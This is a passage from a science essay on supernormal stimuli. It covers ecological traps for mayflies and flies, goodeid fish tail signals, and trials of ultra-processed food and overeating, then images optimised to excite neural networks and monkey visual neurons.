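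A later experiment measured how flies respond to polarisation beyond the natural range. Robertson, Keddy-Hector and colleagues (2018), in *Susceptibility to ecological traps is similar among closely related taxa*, put trays of salad oil beside five tributaries of the Hudson River. They painted the trays in shades from white to black to give polarisations of 16, 28, 51, 87 and 99 per cent. The trays caught 6,720 flies from families whose larvae live in water. In all seven families common enough to analyse, catches tended to rise with polarisation, including above 80 per cent. In two of them, biting midges and long-legged flies, the catch was lower at 99 per cent than at 87.

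The most polarising trays were also the darkest, so the flies may have been responding partly to darkness, although the matt black cloth had attracted few mayflies. With that reservation, the flies preferred stronger polarisation than natural water produces. *Disentangling the visual cues of an evolutionary trap for aquatic insects* (Forgan, Cohen Suárez and colleagues, 2026) suggests a reason. Stronger polarisation can indicate deeper or calmer water, so "more is better" may be a good rule among real ponds and rivers. As in Staddon's argument about gulls' eggs, few surfaces exceeded the range of natural water, so insects were seldom penalised for following the rule too far. Natural tar seeps, which trapped water insects in the Pleistocene, were an exception.

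### What the traps cost

The heaviest recorded losses involve *Ephoron virgo*, a mayfly that swarms at night. After mating, the females fly upstream, offsetting the downstream drift of eggs and larvae. In *Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo* (2015), Szaz, Horvath and colleagues observed them at a lit bridge over the Danube at Tahitótfalu, Hungary. The lamps drew the females up from the river, and many then laid their eggs on the road below, whose asphalt reflected horizontally polarised lamplight. They died soon afterwards. In samples of the carcasses, 99 per cent were female. An earlier report from another site put the number on one illuminated road at 1.5 million in a single night.

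Mayflies respond to both the polarisation and the brightness of light. In a separate test with a torch, horizontally polarised light attracted 5 to 10 times as many mayflies as equally bright unpolarised light. But the unpolarised bridge lamps still drew females away from a river that was reflecting polarised light, so a bright enough lamp can outweigh the polarisation cue for water.

Dead females and eggs are a direct measure of harm to the choosers, but they don't show that the population is shrinking. Szaz and colleagues thought this one bridge was unlikely to threaten a species that lays so many eggs, and said there were no field studies of how such traps affect mayfly numbers. Forgan and colleagues still describe the effect of polarising surfaces on insect populations as unclear.

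The closest thing to a population measurement comes from a bridge over the river Tisza. In *Bridges as optical barriers and population disruptors for the mayfly Palingenia longicauda*, Málnás, Polyák and colleagues (2011) photographed both sides of the bridge once a minute during a swarm. Of the 10,449 mayflies in the photographs, 86 per cent were on the downstream side. This figure does not measure the share of females that failed to cross, because those that turned back soon approached the bridge again and could appear in several photographs.

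Among shed larval skins, females outnumbered males nearly two to one downstream of the bridge, while males slightly outnumbered females upstream. Málnás and colleagues suggest that unmated females held up by the bridge lay more of their eggs downstream, which would skew the sex ratio there because unfertilised eggs produce only daughters. A few females laid eggs on the road, but the main problem was that the bridge interrupted the band of polarised light they were following, so the harm came mainly from a broken cue rather than an exaggerated one.

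### Fish that stopped biting

Another member of the species can also trigger a harmful response. In a sensory trap, a signal exploits a response that is useful in another setting, such as feeding. Stuart-Fox (2005), in *Deception and the origin of honest signals*, notes that when deception harms receivers, senders and receivers can evolve in response to each other, and a deceptive signal might become honest as a result. The example was a study that Constantino Macías Garcia and Elvia Ramirez had just published on goodeids, small fish from central Mexico.

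Males of several goodeid species have a yellow band along the edge of the tail that looks like a wriggling insect larva when the tail moves. Macías Garcia and Ramirez tested six species, three of which have conspicuous bands. To measure the mating response, they gave a female five minutes with two live males in separate compartments and timed her visits to each. For species without a conspicuous band, they painted one on a male's tail with nail varnish. Females of all six species spent more time near the male with the more conspicuous band. One of the six belongs to an early branch of the family and has no band, so the preference is probably older than the band.

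To isolate the feeding response, the researchers put fish in small boxes with only their tails sticking out, rocked the boxes with a motor, and counted bites by other fish that had not eaten for a day. Males bit about as much as females, which suggests that the biting was related to food and not to choosing a mate.

Fish from the species without conspicuous bands bit the banded tails. Those from the early branch attacked a banded tail before a real damselfly larva of the same length, so for them the tail was a supernormal food stimulus. In the three species with conspicuous bands, fish bit rarely or not at all, although the females were still attracted to banded males. Macías Garcia and Ramirez concluded that selection had separated the feeding response from the sexual one. If the fish had simply become less responsive to anything yellow and wriggling, they would have caught fewer real larvae.

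The separation is incomplete. One of the species that ignored its own males' bands bit the brighter bands of other species, and another bit its own species' bands when a real larva was nearby. The three species with conspicuous bands also belong to one branch of the family, so they may not be independent cases.

The evidence that the band became an honest signal is weaker than the evidence that the fish stopped biting it. In one species, males had lost about 5.1 square millimetres of tissue from the band, while females had lost 1.6 from the matching part of the tail. Fish that had to regrow clipped fins lost weight. A large, intact band is therefore a physical burden, and perhaps only a male in good condition can maintain one. But the study didn't test whether males with better bands were healthier or had healthier young, or measure how much the original deception had harmed the females.

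### Why mayflies are still caught

Egri, Száz and colleagues (2017) point out in *Method to improve the survival of night-swarming mayflies near bridges* that large swarms return to lit bridges every year, although the lights have been there for decades. Why hasn't the mayflies' response to the lights changed?

*Introduced species as evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer, Sherman and colleagues, 2005) discusses learning and evolution as two ways for native animals to adjust to a trap created by an introduced species. An animal can learn only if it gets a second chance. A female *Ephoron virgo* lays her eggs and dies the same night, so she can't learn from laying them on a road. A goodeid that bites a tail and gets no food can try something else.

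Evolution can correct the preference only if some females inherit a weaker response. Suppose a few are indifferent to lamps and roads, pass this on to all their young, and do just as well as other females on the river. If the trap destroys all the eggs of 5 per cent of ordinary females, the indifferent type leaves about 1.05 times (1/0.95) as many young as the ordinary type. The table shows how long the indifferent type would take to make up half the population.

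| Ordinary females losing all their eggs | Generations, starting from 1 in 10,000 | Generations, starting from 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 920 | 460 |
| 5% | 180 | 90 |
| 50% | 13 | 7 |

*Ephoron virgo* has one generation a year, so if losses are moderate, a few decades of lighting is too short for much evolutionary change. Severe losses would speed up adaptation, but Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman warn that a trap can drive a population extinct if its numbers fall too low before it adapts. Long unlit stretches of river reduce that danger but also weaken selection, because most females there never encounter a lit bridge.

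The figures in the table are only right if indifference to roads has no drawbacks, which is doubtful. Female mayflies use polarised light to follow the river, and one that responded less to it on roads might also find water less reliably. If she lost 5 per cent of her eggs that way, her advantage in the middle row would disappear. The goodeids could stop biting tails and still eat larvae because they could tell the two apart. Mayflies would need another cue to tell a road from a river. None of these studies tested whether mayflies inherit different responses to light, so the returning swarms show that the preference persists but not which obstacle is responsible.

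### Changing the cue instead

So far, the successful repairs have changed what the insects see rather than the insects themselves. Egri and colleagues hung two bright lamps under each of two bridges, facing downstream, and photographed the nearest street lamps. While the new lamps were on, almost no mayflies left the river. When the researchers switched them off for a few minutes during the main flight, the numbers at the street lamps rose sharply. The method uses the same attraction to light that causes the deaths, but the females and their eggs end up in the water.

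Mészáros, Kriska and Egri (2021), in *Spectral optimization of beacon lights for the protection of night-swarming mayflies*, found that shorter wavelengths attract the mayfly *Ephoron virgo* more strongly. They used the result to design the first permanent set of protective lamps, on the bridge at Tahitótfalu.

A few white lines may be enough to make polarising surfaces, such as solar panels, less attractive to insects. In 2023, Forgan and colleagues set out black oil trays by the Shenandoah River in Virginia on six evenings. White lines covering 2.2 per cent of a tray cut the average catch of long-legged flies by 57.6 per cent. Lines that divided the black area into separate pieces worked no better than lines that left it connected. The researchers took this as support for the idea that these flies judge a surface by the overall share of it that polarises light.

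That explanation fits poorly with the size of the effect. Covering 2.2 per cent of a tray barely changes its average polarisation, and in the Hudson experiment long-legged flies were, if anything, less attracted to 99 per cent polarisation than to 87. Among the trays with lines, the amount of white made no significant difference to the catch. The lines clearly put these flies off, but probably not just by lowering the average polarisation. For other aquatic flies, dividing the black area reduced their numbers when the lines covered 2.2 per cent of the tray but increased them when the lines covered 6.5 per cent.

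## Engineered food and other human superstimuli since the 1970s

Food companies choose recipes because people like them, so food is an obvious place to look for superstimuli made for humans. The Harvard psychologist Deirdre Barrett popularised the idea in *Waistland* (2007), a book about diet and fitness, and extended it to much of modern life in a second book in 2010. In *Supernormal Stimuli*, an essay introducing the second book, she argues that instincts which once drew people to rare necessities now draw them to harmful things they make for themselves. She compares sugary drinks, French fries, pornography and huge-eyed stuffed animals with the dummies that Tinbergen offered to birds.

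Daniel Akst, who reviewed the book for the *Wall Street Journal*, complained that Barrett hadn't compared the harms of these things with their benefits. That would be difficult for most of her examples, because few researchers have measured how much harm the response does or how it changes as the stimulus becomes more extreme. The evidence on food is much better, because researchers have weighed what people eat on different diets and recorded how their bodies changed.

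### Bliss points and mixtures

A company deciding how sweet to make a drink can test it much as Baerends tested eggs. It prepares the drink at several sugar levels, keeps everything else the same, and asks people to rate each version. Ratings usually rise with sweetness up to a certain level and then fall. Product developers call the level with the highest rating the bliss point, a term associated with the American market researcher Howard Moskowitz.

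A bliss point is a peak, so these tests don't show an open-ended preference like the male fritillaries' response to faster flashing. The peak may also lie within the range found in natural foods. A typical cola contains about 11 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, while 100 grams of grapes contain about 15 grams and 100 grams of honey about 80. Breeders have made grapes sweeter, but honey was already that sweet when people's ancestors raided wild hives. The biggest change is that sweet things have become cheaper and more plentiful.

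Fat seems to behave differently. *The battle over “food addiction”*, a review of whether food can be addictive like drugs, cites evidence that people's preference kept rising with fat content, without an upper limit. Adding sugar made fatty foods even more attractive. The fatty foods people like best, such as pizza and cookies, are nearly always rich in carbohydrate too.

That mixture is unusual in nature, and adults who hunted and gathered would have found few foods with it. Human milk does contain both sugar and fat, at about 7 per cent and 4 per cent, although a Brazilian obesity association claims in *Position statement on nutrition therapy for overweight and obesity* that natural unprocessed foods never combine high levels of the two. If fat and carbohydrate each add to a food's attraction, as Tinbergen thought features added to a gull's response, a food rich in both could be more attractive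 than any natural food without being unusually sweet.

### Rats with supermarket food

In *Dietary obesity in adult rats* (1976), Sclafani and Springer gave rats palatable supermarket foods, and the rats became obese. The experiment became a model for later research on "cafeteria diets". But they did not measure how much the rats ate, because the diet was too complex, so the result can't show which foods the rats preferred, or whether taste, variety or something else led them to overeat.

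In later work, rats that first received supermarket food as adults, in addition to their chow, gained excess weight immediately. They lost it rapidly when the experimenters took the supermarket food away, and regained it even faster when the experimenters brought it back. The weight gain therefore depended on the food available, and the rats could still return to a lower weight.

*Snack food intake in ad libitum fed rats* tested the main components of potato chips to find out what makes such food attractive. The rats already had as much ordinary food as they wanted. Neither fat nor carbohydrate alone made them eat as much as chips did, but a mixture of the two came close. The mixture therefore seems to account for most of a potato chip's appeal to rats, although people's preferences may not match theirs.

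### What people will pay for fat and carbohydrate

DiFeliceantonio, Coppin and colleagues (2018) tested the mixture of fat and carbohydrate on people in *Supra-Additive Effects of Combining Fat and Carbohydrate on Food Reward*. Participants bid on foods in an auction while a scanner recorded their brain activity. Some foods were high in fat, some in carbohydrate and some in both. The researchers chose foods that were equally familiar, well liked and caloric, so these factors could not explain differences in the bids.

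People bid more for foods that combined fat and carbohydrate. In the striatum, a brain region involved in valuing rewards, the response to the combination was greater than the sum of the separate responses to fat and carbohydrate, whereas heterogeneous summation would have predicted a response equal to that sum.

The participants also judged the energy density (calories per gram) of the fatty foods more accurately than that of the other two kinds. According to FoodNavigator's *Fat-carb combo intensifies brain reward signals and triggers overeating* (2018), the researchers suggested that artificial sweeteners might have weakened people's association between carbohydrate and energy. They acknowledged that they had not measured how often participants normally ate the foods. A high bid could therefore partly reflect past experience of eating the food, even if people rate all the foods as equally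 familiar.

This experiment is the closest human equivalent to offering a gull two eggs, because it measured how strongly people wanted a food before they ate it. But it doesn't show that the extra value people place on combined fat and carbohydrate leads to obesity. In *Fat and Carbohydrate Interact to Potentiate Food Reward in Healthy Weight*, Perszyk, Hutelin and colleagues (2021) found the effect in people of healthy weight but not in people with overweight or obesity. If the effect caused weight gain, it should be at least as strong in people who had gained weight, unless gaining weight weakens it.

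### Twenty people in a hospital ward

Most diet trials have compared foods by how heavily processed they are, using the NOVA classification. The last of its four groups, ultra-processed food, consists of industrial products made mostly from cheap sources of energy and nutrients, plus additives, with little whole food. Critics consider NOVA too imprecise to support dietary advice.

*Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019) reports the first randomised trial of how an ultra-processed diet affects the amount people eat. Hall and colleagues mention the theory that companies engineer these foods to be supernormally appetising, but they designed the trial to test whether the foods cause overeating at all.

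Twenty adults lived on a ward at the US National Institutes of Health for 28 days. Each spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two weeks on an unprocessed one, in random order. The researchers served three meals a day, kept snacks available at all times, and told participants to eat as much or as little as they liked. The meals and snacks provided about twice the energy each person needed. The meals on the two diets contained similar amounts of energy, sugar, fat, fibre and salt.

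People ate 508 more kilocalories a day (standard error 106) on the ultra-processed diet than on the other diet. Carbohydrate accounted for 280 of these and fat for 230, while protein intake hardly changed. Participants gained an average of 0.9 kilograms on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 on the other. Glucose tolerance, a measure of how well the body handles sugar, did not differ significantly between the diets after two weeks. The trial shows that the ultra-processed diet caused weight gain, but it was too short to show lasting harm to health.

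Participants ate more without reporting clearly greater enjoyment. Their ratings of how pleasant the meals were differed between the diets by 4.8 points on a 100-point scale, which could easily be due to chance. How hungry or full they felt also did not differ significantly between the diets, after allowing for how much they had eaten. Marion Nestle (2024), a nutrition scholar, observes that people on such diets eat far more without noticing it.

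The ratings are weaker evidence than they look, because participants gave them after the first bite of a meal and on only a few days. Hall and colleagues also never let anyone choose between the two diets. If they had, participants might have shown a preference for ultra-processed food, just as the gulls showed small colour preferences only when they could choose between two acceptable eggs.

The difference in intake between the diets nearly disappeared on the one day a week that participants spent in a sealed chamber, which measured how much energy they used. On those days they ate meals reserved for the chamber, averaging 2,651 kilocalories on the ultra-processed diet and 2,627 on the unprocessed one. Either being in the chamber changed how people ate, or those meals lacked whatever caused overeating on other days. If the meals were the reason, ultra-processing alone can't be the cause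 of the overeating.

The gap in intake between the diets also narrowed, because daily intake fell by about 25 kilocalories each day on the ultra-processed diet and by about 8 on the unprocessed one. At that pace, the gap would have closed about three weeks after each diet period ended. But the difference between the two trends narrowly missed statistical significance, and there is no particular reason to expect the trends to stay linear.

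### Density, speed and protein

Something other than taste might therefore explain the extra eating. When CSPI, an American consumer group, asked Hall what the cause was, he answered, "We don't yet know." *Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing?* argues for two possible causes, energy density and eating speed.

The two diets had almost the same energy density when drinks were counted, but only because the researchers had dissolved fibre supplements in the drinks served with the ultra-processed meals. Drinks do little to make people feel full. Without the drinks, the ultra-processed meals contained 1.96 kilocalories per gram, about 85 per cent more than the 1.06 in the unprocessed meals.

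Energy intake rose by roughly a fifth, much less than such a large difference in energy density would have produced if people ate the same weight of food whatever it contained. *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, a reanalysis of the trial, found that people ate 57 per cent more food by weight on the unprocessed diet and still took in less energy, because of the foods they chose. Another reanalysis, *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?*, looked only at the main meals and found that people were sensitive to the calories in energy-rich ones. People therefore seem to correct for most, but not all, of the extra energy density.

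The evidence for eating speed is stronger because researchers have varied it directly. Hall's participants ate ultra-processed meals 7.4 grams and 17 kilocalories a minute faster, perhaps because the food was softer. Those whose speed rose the most also tended to increase their energy intake the most (correlation 0.45), though differences in speed accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in that increase between people.

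In *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025) gave 41 people two diets for two weeks each, one of foods with textures that people eat slowly and the other of foods that people eat fast. The effect on energy intake lasted the full two weeks. Both diets got about 95 per cent of their energy from ultra-processed food, according to *Satiety responsiveness following dietary exposure to ultra-processed foods*, a later analysis of the same trial, so texture, rather than the amount of processing, can explain the difference in intake.

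A third possible explanation is protein. Under the protein leverage hypothesis, people keep eating until they have had enough protein. The ultra-processed diet offered 14 per cent of its energy as protein, compared with 15.6 per cent for the unprocessed diet, so someone who ate the foods in the proportions offered would need about 11 per cent more energy to get the same amount of protein. For a person who normally eats 2,500 kilocalories a day, that is about 280 extra. Hall and colleagues calculated that protein could explain at most about half the effect, and they wondered why participants didn't choose foods with more protein.

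Hall designed a second trial to separate the effects of energy density from those of hyperpalatability, nutrition researchers' term for combinations such as fat with sugar or fat with salt. Participants ate each of four diets for a week. The table describes the meals.

| Diet | Energy from ultra-processed food | Energy from hyperpalatable food | Kilocalories per gram, without drinks |
|---|---|---|---|
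| Minimally processed | 0% | 53% | 0.99 |
| Ultra-processed, dense and hyperpalatable | 88% | 74% | 1.95 |
| Ultra-processed and dense | 80% | 56% | 1.90 |
| Ultra-processed, neither | 81% | 55% | 1.01 |

If density matters most, people should eat about the same amount on the first and fourth diets and much more on the second and third. If the combinations matter most, people should eat more only on the second diet, which would support the superstimulus account. The minimally processed meals got more than half their energy from hyperpalatable food, so ordinary cooking also produces these combinations. BiotechHunter's *Effect of Ultra-processed Versus Unprocessed Diets on Energy Metabolism* lists 66 participants and a completion date of August 2025.

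### Healthier versions of both diets

Other trials have tested whether the result holds outside Hall's ward. In a Japanese trial, nine men with overweight or obesity ate 813.5 more kilocalories a day and gained 1.1 kilograms more during a week on ultra-processed food than on a non-ultra-processed diet. *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence*, a 2026 review, points out that the sample was extremely small and that the diets contained different amounts and types of fibre. It also criticises Hall's trial for comparing dishes as different as ravioli and baked cod.

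*Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines on weight* (Dicken, Jassil and colleagues, 2025) reports the British UPDATE trial, whose design differed most from the others. The researchers gave 55 adults with overweight or obesity two diets, one ultra-processed and one minimally processed, that both followed the UK government's nutritional advice. Participants lived at home, had all their food delivered, and could eat as much as they wanted. They spent eight weeks on each diet, with a four-week break in between.

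Participants lost weight on both diets, an average of 2.06 per cent of body weight on the minimally processed one and 1.05 per cent on the ultra-processed one. They had previously got about two thirds of their energy from ultra-processed food and mostly hadn't followed the dietary guidelines, so even the ultra-processed diet was probably an improvement for them. An ultra-processed diet therefore doesn't always cause weight gain, though processing or something that goes with it still made a difference to weight after eight weeks.

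Dicken and colleagues estimated from changes in body composition that people's daily energy balance was 170 kilocalories lower on the minimally processed diet. That is about a third of the difference in intake that Hall found, although the two figures come from different methods. Triglycerides, a type of blood fat, fell more on the minimally processed diet, but LDL cholesterol, the kind linked to heart disease, fell more on the ultra-processed one.

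Taste may have played a larger part in this trial than in Hall's. Participants rated the flavour of the minimally processed food lower, and ten withdrew while on that diet, compared with none on the ultra-processed diet. This suggests a preference for ultra-processed food, although some may have left because of the inconvenience, since participants also gave the minimally processed meals lower ratings for delivery and preparation. The ultra-processed food was also more energy-dense and came in its branded packaging, which may have influenced how much people ate.

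On the minimally processed diet, people reported fewer savoury cravings and found it easier to resist a food they craved, even though they were losing more weight. This fits the idea that something about ultra-processed food stimulates appetite, but participants knew what they were eating, and some saw the difference in flavour as a drawback.

*A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake* (2026) identified nine published trials and judged them too flawed and too different to combine into a single estimate. In one trial of pregnant women, 40 per cent of participants had no final weight measurement. The advice the women received also hadn't changed how much ultra-processed food they ate, so the trial couldn't test whether such food affects weight.

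*Even when calories and nutrients match, ultraprocessed foods trigger a larger insulin surge* (Dolan, 2026) describes a trial, published in late 2026, in which adults ate an ultra-processed meal and a whole-food meal that researchers had matched on a dozen nutritional measures. The ultra-processed meal caused a substantially larger rise in insulin and a slower shift towards burning carbohydrate, and these differences were related to how people's brains responded to pictures of food. Two meals with the same nutrients can therefore affect the body differently, but a comparison of insulin levels can't show whether this makes people eat more.

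### Is overeating a response to a superstimulus?

The Belgian scholars Andreas De Block and Bart Du Laing had doubts about the food example well before these trials. In a 2010 critique of how evolutionary psychologists use the superstimulus concept, they noted that people may overeat sugary and fatty foods because of the mechanisms that control appetite, rather than because they prefer sweeter or fatter food. They kept the example only because it was so common in the literature.

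In Hall's trial, people ate more without rating the food as significantly more pleasant. This supports the view that the food does too little to make people stop eating, rather than attracting them unusually strongly. Its energy density and how fast people eat it can affect how much they eat before feeling full.

The best reply is that a superstimulus is defined by the strength of the response, and eating is a response. A food can therefore qualify whether or not people enjoy it more, just as a giant egg can qualify whether or not a gull enjoys sitting on it. DiFeliceantonio's participants also bid more for certain foods before eating any, which slow fullness can't explain.

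The first half of that reply stretches the concept too far, because if any food that people overeat counts as a superstimulus, the word no longer identifies a cause. The auction is better evidence, but it concerns mixtures of fat and carbohydrate, whereas the trials compared diets with similar amounts of each. The evidence supports two separate effects: some mixtures are unusually attractive, and some textures and densities make it easy to eat too much.

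The second effect is still a proxy failure. People can't sense calories directly while eating, so taking in enough energy depends on cues such as the volume of food and the time spent chewing. Those cues were probably a fair guide to the energy in the foods human ancestors ate. A soft, dense food delivers its energy before the cues build up, so they are too weak for the amount of energy. This is the reverse of a giant egg, where the cue is too strong.

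De Block and Du Laing also objected that exploiting a bias works differently in a species with culture. Unlike gulls, people make their own supernormal stimuli and can decide to tax them, label them or stop buying them. Barrett partly agrees, since she proposes that people use their large brains to override their instincts.

People can regulate a stimulus, but they don't necessarily succeed. Dicken and colleagues count 14 government obesity strategies in England since 1992 and say the strategies have achieved little. People may also have good reasons to buy ultra-processed foods. In Hall's trial, the ingredients for a week of ultra-processed meals at 2,000 kilocalories a day cost $106, compared with $151 for the unprocessed meals. Someone who buys the cheaper, quicker meal may be responding to its price rather than to an exaggerated cue.

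Their broadest complaint was that evolutionary psychologists still relied on Lorenz and Tinbergen's framework after ethologists had dropped most of it, including the innate releasing mechanism. This mainly weakens Barrett's explanation. Researchers can still measure whether people's response to food rises beyond the natural range without assuming that mechanism, as Ghirlanda and Enquist did for other animals.

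### The argument over sugar

In a 2017 post, Garrabrant used sugar as an example of extremal failure. Humans evolved to like it because it was correlated with nutrition and survival, then sought out so much that it harmed them. A reader objected that sugar was itself a source of calories, which helped people survive, and had never been a proxy for something else, such as vitamins. On this view, an ancestor who found a modern snack cake would have benefited from eating it.

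The reader thought the taste for sugar was accurate, but that sugar eventually becomes harmful while people still want it. The reader wanted to distinguish this from a proxy that someone can "hack", and suggested the bright colours of fruit as a better example of one. People evolved to like those colours because they indicated vitamins, and breeders can now produce the colours without the vitamins.

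Garrabrant replied that the snack cake was why his example worked. People had learned that sugar was good when it was scarce, and that lesson no longer held once they had made it abundant. The reader still thought extrapolating too far was a different kind of mistake, and proposed artificial sweeteners as a true case of a broken proxy because they separate sweetness from calories.

The reader treated sweetness as a proxy for calories, and Garrabrant treated sugar as a proxy for what is good for a person, so they were describing different steps in the same chain of proxies.

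| Link | How it can fail | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sweetness indicates calories | Something sweet contains none | Artificial sweetener |
| Calories improve health | The benefit levels off and then reverses | Too much sugar |

The second row has the same form as the curve V = U − 0.1U², where V rises with U, then falls once U is large. This is extremal failure as Manheim and Garrabrant later defined it, so Garrabrant's example fits his own category. The reader was right that the first row describes another kind of failure, because a sweetener can mislead at an ordinary level of sweetness.

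Experiments suggest that an unreliable link between sweetness and calories can also disturb appetite control, even without excess sugar. Adult male rats given saccharin, so that sweetness didn't predict calories, later ate more and gained more fat than rats whose sweet food contained glucose. They were also worse at cutting back after a sweet, calorie-rich food.

Neither side of the argument explains Hall's result. His participants ate over 500 more kilocalories a day on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed one, but their sugar intake was similar, at about 93 and 97 grams a day respectively. Because the researchers had matched the sugar in the meals, the trial doesn't rule out sugar as a cause of obesity in general, but it shows that people can overeat substantially without eating more sugar.

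### Faces and bodies

The evidence that exaggerated human features act as superstimuli is much weaker than it is for food. In 1994, the psychologist David Perrett and his colleagues made a composite of the women's faces that raters had found most attractive. People preferred it to an average of the whole set, and liked it even more when a computer exaggerated the differences between the two. The result resembles peak shift, but averaging makes a face less extreme than many of the faces that went into it, so even the exaggerated composite may have been within the natural range. Such experiments also measure only how people rate pictures. To support Barrett's claims about pornography or big-eyed toys, researchers would have to show that people choose these over real partners or children and are worse off as a result.

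## Images optimised to excite neural networks and brain cells since 2013

Perrett's group decided in advance what to exaggerate in attractive faces by computer, and Baerends's group decided in advance which features of an egg to vary. Experiments like these miss any strong stimulus that nobody thinks of building. An artificial neural network allows a more thorough search, because a computer can calculate how each pixel of an image affects the network's response and then adjust all the pixels.

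### Searching for the strongest response

Researchers call this method activation maximisation. They take a trained network, fix its weights and choose one unit, such as the output for "bell pepper". Starting with an image of random noise, they calculate how the unit's output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. They change every pixel a little in the direction that raises the output, then repeat the process with the new image. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) shows an image made this way that the network labels a bell pepper, but in which people can't recognise anything. To get a recognisable picture, researchers have to add a constraint that keeps the image similar to photographs. Similar searches can find text that a reward model scores highly.

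The search is so effective because many small changes add up when they all push a unit's output in the same direction. A colour image 227 pixels square consists of 154,587 numbers. Suppose a unit multiplies each number by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results. Randomly raising or lowering each number by 0.01 typically shifts the total by about 0.04, because most of the changes cancel out. If each change is instead chosen to raise the total, the total rises by about 15.5.

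A classifier with 1,000 classes converts its outputs into percentages by raising e to the power of each output and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If the other 999 outputs stay at zero, an output of 15.5 gives its class a confidence of 99.98 per cent. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but many behave roughly like one when the input changes slightly.

Optimisation that starts from a photograph instead of noise can produce an adversarial example, an image altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change a neural network's classification. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues used this method to make a network label a photograph of a school bus as an ostrich.

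### Meaningless images and near-total confidence

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune searched for images that two networks would label with high confidence. One network recognised handwritten digits. The other, a version of AlexNet trained on 1.3 million photographs, sorted images into 1,000 classes.

The researchers mainly used simulated evolution. Their program kept the highest-scoring image so far for each class, randomly altered copies of it, and replaced it whenever a copy scored higher. In some runs the program mutated each pixel separately. In others it mutated a formula that generated the whole image, which favoured symmetry and repetition.

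| Network | What mutated | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
| Digits | Formula | 200 | 99.99% |
| Photographs | Pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| Photographs | Formula | 5,000 | 88.11% |

Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for recognisable images, because people had produced such images with the same kind of formula by repeatedly selecting the ones they liked. Instead, most were abstract patterns with a few of the class's distinguishing features. The "baseball" image, for example, had red stitching on a white background. Many images repeated one feature, and deleting some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. The extra copies had therefore raised its confidence even though they made the image less like a real object, much as heterogeneous summation would predict.

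Their main explanation was that a network trained only to tell classes apart assigns every possible image to one of them, including images unlike any photograph. The region it assigns to a class can be much larger than the region that real examples occupy, and training doesn't lower the network's confidence in the part with no real examples. Staddon's argument about gulls' eggs is similar.

The formula-based search did worst on dogs and cats. The training set had many breeds of both, so the network had learned from many similar images of different breeds. Nguyen and colleagues thought these extra examples might have made the classes harder to fake. Another possibility was that an image with the features of one breed also scored highly for similar breeds, which divided the network's confidence among them.

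They also added 9,000 fooling images to the photograph network's training set as a separate class. When they evolved new images against the retrained network, the median confidence fell from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent. But the network had partly learned to detect the style of formula-generated images, since it also classed 45 of 70 recognisable pictures bred by people as fooling images. Fifteen rounds of retraining didn't help the digit network.

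AlexNet's first choice of label was wrong for about 43 per cent of test photographs, and image models have improved greatly since then. Many are now vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture in words. A common defence against misleading images is adversarial training, in which developers generate such images during training and teach the network to label them correctly. This reduces the network's errors on misleading images but does not eliminate them.

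Researchers are still developing defences, including ways to recognise manipulated images, as in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026). Confidence scores also remain a problem. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) tested how small optimised changes to images affect measures of confidence in four recent models, using only changes that left the models' answers exactly the same.

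### Images that monkey neurons helped to evolve

Researchers can't calculate a living brain's response to every pixel, but they can use a cell's firing as the score in an evolutionary search. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues did this with cells in the inferotemporal cortex of macaques in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network* (2019). The inferotemporal cortex is a late stage of visual processing, where many cells respond to complex shapes such as faces.

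The researchers used a generator, a network trained on photographs that turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture. Each search started with 40 random textures, which they flashed for a tenth of a second each while the monkey looked at a fixed point. A program kept the ten lists whose pictures made the cell fire most, then combined and mutated the lists to make 30 new ones. It repeated this for up to 250 generations, over one to three hours.

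In 46 experiments on six monkeys, the researchers compared each site's strongest response to an evolved image with its strongest response to a natural one. The difference was significant in 25 experiments, and the evolved image produced the stronger response in 24 of them. At one site, the response to natural images was stronger by 3.7 per cent of the site's maximum firing rate. That site responded most to photographs of one of the monkeys' caretakers in a protective mask and gown.

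The sets of natural images had at most 2,550 pictures, so a larger set might have included one that produced a stronger response. But when Ponce and colleagues tested their method on an artificial network, most of the evolved images produced a stronger response than any of more than 1.4 million photographs. For a unit that detects honeycombs, the response to the evolved image was about 1.4 times the response to the best photograph.

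The natural images that most excited one monkey brain cell were mostly of monkeys' heads and bodies. The images evolved to excite it showed a brown shape topped by a smaller, pinkish one with dark spots. Two days later, the researchers tested the cell again with both kinds of image, showing each 10 to 12 times, and the images from late in the evolution still drew stronger responses. Ponce and colleagues suggest that such images may exaggerate features beyond anything a monkey would normally encounter.

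### Designing images with a model of the brain

Also in 2019, Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo searched for images using a network model of the visual system rather than the cells themselves. According to MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test*, they matched units in the model to cells in V4, an intermediate visual area, by comparing their responses to the same pictures. They then used the model to design abstract images that should excite particular cells. On average, these images made the cells about 40 per cent more active than did natural images like those used to train the model.

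The model was much less accurate outside its training range, at about 54 per cent for the designed images compared with nearly 90 per cent for natural ones. It could still be used to design images that raised firing, but it didn't accurately predict by how much. Ren and Bashivan (2024) reanalysed the recordings using 38 networks in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution*. One network, which they tested in detail, gave good predictions for 85 per cent of recording sites on natural images but only 38 per cent on designed ones. Adversarially trained networks often did better.

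Researchers have tested some of these images only in models. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) describes images optimised to excite particular areas in a model of the brain. All the images for the face area contained facial features, but a real brain may not respond to them as the model predicts.

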